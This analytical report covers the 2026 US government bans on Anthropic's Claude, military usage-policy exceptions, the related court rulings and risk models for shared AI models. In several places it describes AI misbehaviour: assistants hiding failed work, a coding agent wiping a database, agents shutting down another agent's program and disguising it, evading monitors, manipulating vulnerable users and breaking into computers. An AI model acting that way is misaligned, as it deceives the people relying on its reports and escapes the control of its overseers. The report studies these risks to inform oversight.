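In late February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon began its own ban. The two actions allow a rough comparison of how quickly civilian and military organisations can withdraw the same supplier's models.

Civilian agencies cut off access to Claude within days. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, immediately suspended Claude on the AI platform it runs for other agencies. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended Claude on 3 March. Claude was off the Treasury's systems by the end of that week.

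The Pentagon's chief information officer gave its units 180 days from 5 March, a deadline that the department missed.

Isolation is probably not the main reason for the gap. Trump's order gave agencies like the Pentagon six months. An injunction suspended the bans from 26 March but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. Claude was also part of Maven, which people were using for real operations. The intelligence unit could switch off its assistant in minutes by blocking its analysts' access, but replacing it would take much longer because any substitute needs testing and approval. A unit that depended on the assistant might therefore keep using a model it knew was faulty.

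Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, but Anthropic could do little more because it could not remove the model itself.

### Warning signs and who could see them

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, adapts a method that American intelligence analysts developed in the Cold War to spot preparations for an attack. It distinguishes an indicator, a behaviour that would signal trouble if it happened, from an indication, a documented case of that behaviour. It draws on four closed-door discussions in 2025 with staff of AI companies, research organisations and universities, and on two simulated crises.

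They propose seven indicators but do not discuss who could see them on a classified network. The last column applies the indicators to the intelligence unit's assistant.

| Indicator | Possible evidence | Who could see it in the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals) | Missing or inconsistent reasoning, invented justifications | Someone who reads the assistant's reasoning, if the system keeps it |
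| Manipulation | Different treatment of users who are easier to influence | Someone who compares many users' logs |
| Deception | Different answers in tests and in real use | Someone with both the developer's test results and the unit's logs |
| Self-preservation | Concealed errors, resistance to being shut down or changed | System administrators, for resistance, and analysts who check sources, for errors |
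| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Unexpected network connections or requests for access | The network's security staff |
| Goal misgeneralization (learning a goal that matched the intended one only in training) | Poor results on unfamiliar work | Analysts who later learn the right answer |
| Drift | Unlogged changes to the model | Anyone who can compare its weights with the original copy |

The unit is best placed to see unauthorised resource acquisition, because military networks already have staff who look for unusual connections. Drift may be the easiest to rule out, since a delivered model's weights do not change. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues support this indicator with a study that compared the March and June 2023 versions of ChatGPT. These were separate OpenAI releases, so the study is weak evidence that an untouched copy would drift. The assistant's answers could still change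 if the unit edited its prompt or added documents, but the unit could check for those changes itself.

Deception is harder to detect because the developer has the test results and the unit has the logs, and someone would need both to see that the assistant behaves better in tests than at work. Manipulation may be harder still. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite research in which models learned to target vulnerable users and behave well with everyone else, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable. A unit with 30 analysts might have one such person or none, so it would learn little from its own logs.

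The scheme also has warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, people have seen the indicators only in research. At level 2, there have been isolated incidents in real use, and at level 3, incidents show a consistent pattern across different deployments. At level 4, incidents are widespread and have caused measurable harm. At level 5, people can no longer contain the system.

Secrecy can keep a warning at too low a level. Suppose the bank's agent hides a failed test and the unit's assistant hides a missing file in the same week. Someone who knew about both might see the beginning of a pattern and consider level 3, but the bank and the unit would each see an isolated incident, which is level 2.

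The levels are loosely defined. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues find three indicators, along with concealment and real damage, in the case of the coding agent that wiped a production database. These features fit several of the criteria for level 4, but the researchers describe the case as isolated and quickly contained. They take no position on the current level.

They conclude, more usefully, that one-off tests will not be enough for the next generation of models, and that somebody must monitor models continuously after deployment. On a classified network, only the customer or people the customer lets in can do this. Anthropic has reportedly placed about six engineers at the National Security Agency, so a developer's staff can sometimes work inside, though these engineers reportedly worked on offensive cyber operations.

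They also expect deceptive behaviour to go unnoticed for longer where there is little outside testing or verification. They are writing about poor and conflict-affected countries, but a classified network in a rich country can have the same weakness.

### What the White House has arranged with AI companies

In 2026 the White House began working with AI companies to test models before release. An order that Trump signed on 2 June asks developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). The arrangement is voluntary and applies to models with advanced cyber abilities, which the government measures with a classified benchmark.

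Few details are public. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reported that the White House invited companies to review its framework in early August. The White House finalised the framework that month but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reported that lawmakers had criticised the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc".

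The columnist in Semafor's *View* defends some of the secrecy. He argues that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so the government has little to hide, and that the framework's real use is to give officials early notice of new abilities. If he is right, completing the process does not certify a model as safe.

The government also has some influence over civilian releases. According to a CNBC report relayed by the Greek site reporter.gr, the government temporarily blocked access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on national security grounds and restored it after weeks of negotiations with Anthropic. A White House official denied that the government approves or rejects releases and said that companies cooperate voluntarily.

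Testing a model before release makes sense when a bank and an army will share it, because testing can catch a fault in the weights before either customer has them. But a test of cyber ability would not show whether a model hides failed work. Nothing public about the framework covers faults discovered after release. The framework gives the government early access to commercial models, but there is no public sign that developers get comparable access to information about military use.

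### Whether news of a fault reaches the other customer

When the bank finds a fault in weights it shares with the intelligence unit, the unit's model already has the same fault, though the unit may not know. The bank tells the developer, and the developer can tell the Pentagon, but no publicly documented rule requires it to. A corrected model would arrive later still, after training, testing and approval.

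A warning would probably help the unit sooner than a new model. Suppose the unit asks its assistant 400 questions a day, records fail to load in 2% of them, and the assistant hides 5% of those failures. If a corrected model takes 120 days to arrive, the number of hidden failures in the meantime is:

400 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 120 = 48

If a warning arrives after three days and the unit immediately starts displaying a list of files that failed to load, analysts would face only about one unannounced failure. The assistant would still have the fault, but analysts could see its effects in the list.

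If the unit discovers the fault first, the developer learns of it only if the Pentagon decides to tell it. The Pentagon could have good reasons to stay silent, since a full description might reveal what the unit was working on, and an enemy who learned of the fault could exploit it in every copy of the model. American agencies face a similar choice when they find flaws in ordinary software, and they sometimes keep a flaw secret so that they can use it. An intelligence agency could be tempted to do the same with a fault in a model that foreign governments also use. The bank would then keep running a model that someone in its own government knew was faulty.

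A reporting rule could deal with most of this without exposing secret work:

- A developer that confirms a serious fault tells every customer running the affected weights, or a version made from them, within three days. It includes a test that reproduces the fault.
- A military customer runs the test on its own version and reports how often the fault appeared, without any operational details.
- A military customer that finds a fault first recreates it with invented documents and sends the example to staff at the developer who have security clearance.
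- An independent office with clearance keeps the reports from both sides and publishes yearly totals.

The Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence would be an obvious choice for the last job. But its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). An office that reports to the White House might find it hard to publish figures that embarrass the Pentagon.

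The totals would also help show whether the military and civilian versions fail in different ways. Suppose customers reported 30 civilian faults and 24 of them also appeared in the military version. That is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 63% to 90%, which would be strong evidence that most faults are shared. If only six appeared in both, civilian experience would be a poor guide to military risk.

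The unit would have to rewrite the developer's test in its own report format before reporting that a fault was absent, because a test that looks like the bank's coding work could miss a fault that intelligence reports trigger.

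## Usage-policy exceptions for government and military customers

A developer that cannot see or correct its model on a classified network can still write rules for its use into the contract. Some of these contracts give governments permissions that other customers do not get, so the difference between military and civilian use is clearer in the contracts than in the models. In February 2026 Anthropic lost its place as a Pentagon supplier over two such usage rules. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the same day and claimed that its technical controls protect better than written rules.

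### How a usage policy works

A usage policy lists what customers agree not to do with a model. It is part of a contract, so it binds organisations and the people who work for them. A bank that accepts the policy, for example, has to make sure its staff follow it. The Pentagon, however, got Claude through other companies' platforms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, those companies agreed to a separate policy for the department's work.

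Some usage limits are moral, while others reflect what the model can safely handle. Anthropic's policy, as the court quotes the company, includes the second kind, for "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready".

The court called the military policy "a purely contractual limit". Breaches are hard to find because Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, so the company would have to learn of one from the customer, a contractor or a journalist.

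Asking questions can also hurt a vendor. The Pentagon used an Anthropic executive's question about one operation as evidence against the company. Press reports that Anthropic put in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

If the bank broke the rules, the developer could suspend its account the same day. If the intelligence unit broke them, the developer could complain, refuse to supply the next version or end the contract, but the unit's copy would keep working.

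### How the exceptions grew

In January 2024 OpenAI removed the explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy to allow some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools. It kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or hurt people. The general policy stopped treating soldiers differently, so this was not really an exception. An army logistics officer could use ChatGPT on the same terms as a civilian logistics manager.

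In June 2024, Anthropic kept its general rules but wrote exceptions for government agencies that it selected. These agencies could use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. The bans on designing weapons and on malicious cyber operations stayed in place.

By January 2026 the policy for the Pentagon's partners also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. RedState also lists weapons development. The original exception, made less than two years earlier, was for reading intelligence.

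In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

Anthropic's exceptions depended on who the customer was. An exception for a whole agency can cover both an archive scanner and a targeting system, although a model's mistakes matter far more in the targeting system.

In autumn 2025, while discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks* cited a Reuters report that Emil Michael had told technology executives he wanted their models at every level of classification. Military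 officials thought American law was a sufficient limit and the companies' own rules were unnecessary.

### The two limits Anthropic kept

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, which attack without a person making the decision.

Anthropic's reasons for the limits were partly technical. Amodei told Michael by email that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also thought that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. In January he wrote that the limits were based on knowledge of how these particular models behave and fail.

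Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". So the limits were both a warning about a product and a moral position, and the Pentagon responded mostly to the moral position.

The Pentagon had a serious argument that elected leaders decide how the armed forces fight in a democracy, and that a supplier able to forbid a lawful operation has power that nobody voted to give it. Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for permission to go beyond a limit. A commander under missile attack would hardly have time for that call. The court found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in military decisions beyond its usage policy.

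The scope of the limits is also disputed. Freedom Bunker quotes Michael telling CNBC in November 2026 that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, which is much of what defence contractors do. That conflicts with RedState's list of permitted uses, though Michael may have had a different version of the terms in mind.

The Pentagon had worked under the restrictions for two years. During that time, its security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it for top secret work.

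On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses or be designated a supply-chain risk, a label officials normally use for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat Claude as both a danger to national security and an essential product.

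Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation on X and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal decision on 3 March. The following morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

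### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, and on 9 March the company challenged each designation in a different court. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in August. In September the D.C. Circuit ruled against the company in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | Military procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
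|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court and date | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
| Why the Pentagon acted, in the court's view | To punish public criticism | Because contract talks had failed |
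| Outcome | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin found that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for speaking publicly, and had denied the company a fair process. She pointed out that Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's attitude and ideology, and that officials had kept negotiating with a supplier they called hostile. She also said the Pentagon was free to choose another AI supplier.

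The government's lawyers conceded that their fear of a poisoned model would remain whatever the contract said. Lin concluded that the company could not have avoided the designation just by accepting the Pentagon's terms. The government was in effect arguing that the danger was in the weights, in which case removing two limits from the contract would not have made Claude any safer to buy.

The D.C. Circuit case centered on the word "manipulate". According to RedState, Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned for the majority that Anthropic manipulates how Claude functions by deliberately training it to refuse some requests. He had "no reason to doubt" that the company's intentions were noble, but considered its motives irrelevant. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes his conclusion that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic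 might manipulate Claude's design.

By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that the company trains Claude and could supply new versions, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The majority also cited tasks that Claude had refused, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*.

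The majority moves quickly from Anthropic's contract terms to the behavior of its model. Anthropic wanted a customer to promise to observe two limits, and breaking those promises would not have made Claude stop working. Trained refusals are separate, and the company had already reduced them in Claude Gov. The majority's fear is not absurd, since a company that refuses to sell a product for one purpose might also be tempted to build that refusal into it. But every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on this reading the Pentagon could treat any of them as a risk.

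In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats. The law firm worries about ordinary suppliers, such as a cloud company that warns that it will cut off a customer who does not pay.

In late 2026 both rulings were in force. According to Harris and Cho, Lin's order permanently blocks one designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. The other designation still lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems. Contractors may have to identify and report any use of Claude in their government work, and stop if the department tells them to. Whether this covers general office work not tied to a particular contract will depend on the case.

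On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. They argued that Congress gave this court sole authority over such designations, so its ruling applies to every defence contractor in the country (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*).

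On 18 November, the government opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing in the D.C. Circuit, according to Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because that court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample. The court does not seem to have announced a decision by early December.

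### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, published part of the wording the next day and added to it on 2 March. The Pentagon may use the company's models "for all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI nevertheless says it has three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores.

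The contract is looser than the red lines. It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the clause does not apply where no rule requires human control. The Pentagon's directive on such weapons, which the contract cites, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not require a person to approve each strike.

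OpenAI says that later changes in law or policy would not weaken these limits, because the contract refers to the rules as they stand today. That is clearest for the directive, which the contract cites by date (25 January 2023). The clause about human control has no date, so a government lawyer could argue that it follows whatever policy is in force at the time.

The first version of the surveillance clause ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The much stronger March addition states that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" and covers personal data that the government buys from companies. OpenAI said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services.

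The word "intentionally" matters for loss of control because it limits the clause to what officials set out to do and leaves out a model that goes further on its own. Amodei was partly worried that a model might collect more about Americans than its user intended. An analyst who asked a lawful question and received a file on somebody's neighbours would not have intentionally used the system for surveillance.

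OpenAI relies on more than the contract. It provides its models only through the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as a computer inside a drone. It runs the safety stack itself and can update the classifiers. Engineers with security clearances work with the government, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". If the government broke the contract, OpenAI could end it.

Less is public about Google and xAI. According to The Decoder, both made agreements similar to OpenAI's February deal for GenAI.mil, which lifted many of the usual restrictions but left some safeguards in place. Neither company appears to have published its terms for classified networks. Hegseth's January order should have put "any lawful use" into the deals the Pentagon announced in May, but OpenAI's contract combines that phrase with some limits, so the other contracts may too.

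### Whether architecture protects better than policy

OpenAI argues that its approach is safer because other companies reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. That is a fair description of Claude Gov. But OpenAI is a competitor describing its own product, and no outsider has published a check of how its controls work on a classified network. Amodei, also a competitor, reportedly dismissed the controls as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

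Keeping a model off edge devices stops a drone from using it to choose targets after losing contact with its base. While the drone is connected, though, ordinary software could send its camera images to the cloud, ask the model to choose a target and pass the answer back without a person seeing it. OpenAI says the cloud deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons, but in this case the protection would come from the safety stack and the contract.

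Screening requests is harder for the safety stack because the text of a request often does not show whether the request is allowed. For example, "Summarise this person's travel over the past year" may be lawful if the person is a foreign agent but unlawful if she is an American whom nobody has authority to investigate. The model may never receive the document that shows which case applies.

Forbidden requests are also probably rare, which makes them expensive to find. Suppose military users send 100,000 requests a day and ten of them break the rules. A classifier catches 90% of those ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The share of flagged requests that are real breaches is:

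(0.9 × 10) / (0.9 × 10 + 0.01 × 99,990) ≈ 0.9%

Reviewers would have to read about 1,000 requests a day to find nine breaches. At five minutes each, that is 84 hours a day, or ten to eleven full-time people with clearances. OpenAI has not said how many cleared staff it has or which requests they can read. Making the classifier less sensitive would reduce the work, but OpenAI would then miss more breaches.

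Even so, finding nine breaches is better than finding none, which is roughly what Anthropic could expect from its own monitoring. A developer that runs the system can also suspend access while it investigates. OpenAI's claim is therefore partly right. Its controls are better at detecting and stopping a forbidden use, but classifiers can only enforce the rules they are given, and Anthropic's two limits were clearer about what was forbidden.

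OpenAI's architecture has another advantage, which the company barely mentions in its defence of the deal. A developer that runs the system has a chance to find faults that nobody thought to prohibit, such as an assistant hiding failed searches.

Michael had feared that Anthropic could switch off or alter its model during an operation, which Anthropic could not do. Yet the Pentagon chose OpenAI, which is much closer to having that power because it runs its safety stack and can update it while the Pentagon is using the model. The Pentagon may trust OpenAI more, or may have cared mainly about the phrase "all lawful purposes".

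### Policy as a limit on loss of control

The intelligence unit's main problem is that its assistant may rank units without mentioning that the supply records failed to load. Every policy described here would allow the assistant to be used for ranking units, because that use is lawful, involves no Americans' private data and leaves the decision to an analyst. The phrase "all lawful purposes" concerns officials' authority to act, and they can have full authority to rely on a model that does not work.

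A usage policy binds people and does not change the model's tendencies. If a bank's agent hides failures because of its weights, a military unit's assistant with the same weights has the same tendency, whatever either customer has signed. The model may have learned in training to follow some of the policy's rules, but that learning is stored in the weights, which a contract does not change.

A policy can keep a model out of the places where a failure would do the most damage. If the Pentagon keeps a promise not to let Claude fire weapons by itself, an undetected fault in Claude cannot make it fire one. Of Anthropic's two limits, the one on autonomous weapons therefore does more to prevent loss of control than the one on surveillance, which mostly restricts what officials may do. However, the surveillance limit would also have reduced the harm from a model that collected too much data.

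However, one company's refusal does not stop the military from using other companies' models. The Pentagon replaced Claude with models from suppliers that had accepted its wording. If the Pentagon is determined to have an autonomous weapon, Anthropic's limit may only change whose weights the weapon uses, and the replacement could be less reliable.

A law would bind the Pentagon and all its suppliers. According to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI said in July that it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses and that companies should help inform such decisions but not make them alone. It is not clear which uses the company means.

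Exceptions can also change the system itself. Claude refused requests that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was entitled to make. Developers therefore tend to follow a new permission with a technical change, such as lifting a filter or training the model to refuse less, which can also alter its other behaviour.

Removing a filter can increase the risk of loss of control even if the customer is trustworthy. A filter that blocks code for breaking into computers does so whoever wanted it, whether a criminal asked for the code or an agent wrote it unprompted because its task had become difficult. When a developer lifts the filter so that a military cyber unit can do its job, the unit loses both protections. The developers had lowered such safeguards for testing before the break-ins by Anthropic's models and the attack on Hugging Face, but a military exception could have the same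 effect.

Usage-policy exceptions give some support to the view that military and civilian failures differ, because a cyber unit and a bank would have different protections around the same weights. The protections can vary, so a developer can limit the danger by making the exception narrow. If a cyber unit needs a model that will write attack code, a broad exception would lift the filter for everyone in the unit, for any lawful purpose. A narrower one would lift it for 12 named operators, for 90 days, and only against a list of practice machines.

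If the narrow exception existed only in the contract, it would still be only a promise. But the unit's network staff could use the same list to decide which addresses the model can reach, and an agent that tried to attack a different machine would then have no route to it.

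## How disposition and deployment combine into risk

A third position is that loss of control takes both a model inclined to misbehave and a deployment that lets it. The Safety Report's three conditions for loss of control support this position, and people who hold modest versions of the other two views could accept it. It is harder to work out how the two factors combine.

### Predicting loss of control from three scores

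Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, borrowed an idea from criminology, that harmful conduct takes motivation, ability and weak control at the same time. They gave each model a score for three factors:

- Misaligned motive (M) covers tendencies such as seeking power, protecting its own continued operation and flattering users.
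- Harm-enabling capability (C) covers working without human help, hacking, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.
- Monitoring evasion (E) covers recognising a monitor, deceiving it and sabotaging it.

The group measured 13 aspects of these factors with 29 tasks, averaged the results on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplied them:

score = M × C × E

A model with factor scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 would score 0.12 overall. The 13 models tested, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 0.06 and 0.17.

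The group ran the models as agents through 400 simulated cases to check whether the score predicts anything. In one scenario, an agent short of memory on a shared computer can shut down another agent's program and pass this off as routine. A case counted as a failure only if the agent took the dangerous action and the monitor, GPT-4.1, missed it.

The models' scores had a correlation of 0.84 with their average failure rates. That is high, but there were only 13 models, five of them versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. For individual models in individual scenarios, the correlation fell to 0.57, so the score explained only about a third of the variation. The score is therefore better at ranking models than at predicting where a given model will fail, and the bank and the intelligence unit mostly need to predict where their model will fail.

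Some of the measurements are also questionable. In one scenario, the system prompt includes an instruction to keep a secret copy of malicious code, so a model that does so may only be obeying a bad operator. One task for misaligned motive gives a model a worse score the more clarifying questions it asks, yet OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it did not check back enough. GPT-4.1 also judged whether the dangerous act had happened, so the monitor and the judge may miss the same things.

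All three factors describe the model, and every model faced the same scenarios, so the results show more about differences between weights than about how weights and deployments combine. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model how the factors interact, and that simulations are only a substitute for real loss of control.

The study's closest test of the combination was an attempt to make one model, Qwen3.5-27B, safer. Fine-tuning it against its three worst motives cut its failure rate from 0.32 to 0.25, with little loss of general ability. Telling the monitor which kinds of evasion the model was best at cut the rate only to 0.30. Doing both cut it to 0.22. The expected result is about 0.23 whether the two effects multiply (0.25 × 0.30 / 0.32) or add, so the experiment can't show that they multiply. It does show that a change to the weights and a change to the monitoring can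 each help when the other is in place.

### A dangerous state with nothing yet wrong

Stix and colleagues argue for a similar position. They expect society to enter a "state of vulnerability", in which an advanced AI system has enough ability, access and permissions to cause loss of control, or could get them by itself. Society can be in this state before anything has gone wrong, and loss of control then needs only a catalyst, which could be misalignment or a pure malfunction.

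People could become vulnerable to a loss of control by giving an AI system too much access, or the system could gain that access by finding a way round its limits. If a bank gave a highly capable agent control of its payment systems, the agent might work perfectly for years before something triggered a loss of control.

The group thinks most paths from this state eventually lead to loss of control, because nobody can prove in advance that a system will never malfunction. If a catalyst has a 1% chance of appearing each year, there is about a 40% chance of at least one within 50 years, and the total approaches certainty over a long enough time. But it approaches certainty only if the yearly chance doesn't fall too quickly. If that chance started at 1% and halved every year, the total would never reach 2%. The group gives no probabilities, so its argument is a better reason to prepare for a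 catalyst than to expect one. It proposes keeping loss of control "suspended" with several layers of testing, monitoring and limits, which amounts to holding the yearly chance down.

### Risk as a product

For a particular harm in a particular place, the reasoning can be written as:

expected harm = d × t × a × u × S

Here d is the chance that the model has the disposition, t the chance that the setting triggers it, a the chance that the model can carry out the act, u the chance that nobody catches it in time, and S the severity. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

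The table applies this to the bank's agent and the unit's assistant over one year. It covers two dispositions, hiding failed work and breaking into other computers to finish a task. Every number is invented, and the monetary cost of a military mistake leaves out any deaths.

| | Bank: hidden failure | Unit: hidden failure | Bank: break-in | Unit: break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model has the disposition (d) | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
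| Setting triggers it (t) | 80% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Model can act on it (a) | 100% | 100% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Nobody catches it in time (u) | 5% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of harm | 0.4% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Severity (S) | $5 million | $50 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Expected harm | $20,000 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $1,000 |

With these numbers, the unit's expected harm from hidden failures is 50 times the bank's, while the bank's expected harm from break-ins is 100 times the unit's. Both customers use the same weights, and neither is safer on both counts.

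If retraining halved both dispositions, every figure in the bottom row would halve. The bank would save $60,000, and the unit would save about $500,000 once the new version reached the classified network. A fix in one deployment helps only that customer. If displaying a list of files that failed to load cut the unit's chance of missing a hidden failure from 40% to 2%, the unit would save $950,000. If a stricter network filter cut the bank's chance of a possible break-in from 10% to 1%, the bank would save $90,000.

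In this example, each customer gains more from its own fix than from retraining, but the developer has many customers. If 1,000 banks used the model in the same way, retraining would save them a total of $60 million, including savings for banks that would never have installed a better filter.

### When both sectors fail together

The product treats each customer separately, which hides the main danger of sharing a model. A common-cause failure is one in which several systems fail together because they share a fault. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of a serious fault, and the fault makes each sector that uses the model fail half the time. If the sectors share the model, the chance that both fail is:

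0.10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%

If they use independent models with the same odds, both models must have a fault:

(0.10 × 0.5) × (0.10 × 0.5) = 0.25%

| | Shared model | Independent models |
|---|---|---|
| A given sector fails | 5% | 5% |
| Both sectors fail | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| At least one sector fails | 7.5% | 9.75% |
| Second sector fails, if the first has | 50% | 5% |

Sharing the model makes a double failure ten times as likely, but neither sector becomes more likely to fail, and the chance that at least one fails falls slightly. The expected number of failures stays the same, so sharing does extra damage only if two failures at once do more harm than two separate ones. They might, because if the bank's payments to a fuel supplier stop in the same week that the intelligence unit misjudges which troops need fuel, each failure makes the other harder to fix.

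The last row of the table shows how useful a warning from the bank would be to the unit. A failure at the bank raises the unit's chance of failing from 5% to 50% if they share a model, and leaves it at 5% if they don't.

Sharing a model multiplies the chance of a double failure by 1 divided by the chance of the fault. If the fault has a 1% chance, a double failure would be 100 times as likely with a shared model as with independent ones, though its chance would still be only 0.25%. Better testing makes double failures rarer without reducing the relative benefit of independence.

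### Whether several suppliers make failures independent

The Pentagon now wants several suppliers for its own use, mainly for reasons other than shared faults. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes defence leaders' shock at how much they depended on Anthropic and their fear of losing access. In May, Emil Michael promised that "never again we'll be single-threaded with any one model" (*Pentagon will 'never again' rely on a single AI provider, official says*, Defense One, 2026). He later told reporters, including Vincent, that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because the supplier might have fallen behind its competitors.

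Having several suppliers clearly helps with both problems. Whether it also protects against a fault in a model depends on how the Pentagon uses them. Rand Waldron, an Oracle executive, told reporters that the department wants to replace Anthropic with four model providers, and he expects different models to handle different jobs, such as writing code, managing supplies or targeting. If each job has one model, each job is as exposed as before. With four independent models and a 10% chance of a fault in each, the chance that at least one has a fault is:

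1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

If the Pentagon used several different models, it would be more likely to have a faulty one somewhere, but much less likely to have the same fault everywhere. To catch errors, a unit would have to put the same question to two models and investigate when they disagree, which costs more and takes longer.

There are also fewer independent systems than suppliers. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), Michael describes two of the eight companies, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, as infrastructure providers. ChatGPT and Grok both run inside Maven, so if Maven gives them the same outdated reports, both can reach the same wrong conclusion. Some American allies also use Maven to share intelligence with Washington, according to EuroZprávy.cz's *Pentagon trucuje. Nedostal plný přístup k AI od Anthropicu, tak se pomstil*. An error by any model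 on the platform could therefore spread to them.

Different companies' models may not be independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined hundreds of models and found that they often chose the same wrong answer. On one set of tests, two related Llama models gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong, as one would expect of a civilian model and a lightly tuned military version. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although there is no public sign of a direct link between them. More accurate models also tended to have more strongly correlated errors, so a buyer who picks several of the best may get models that make the same mistakes.

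Other results are weaker or more mixed. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions, and all four got six wrong. The models were often confident in the wrong answers they shared, so agreement between models from different companies was not good evidence that an answer was right. But the sample was small, and at least one comparison was not statistically significant. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 everyday calculations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers correlated with those of most of the other models at only about 0.38 to 0.54.

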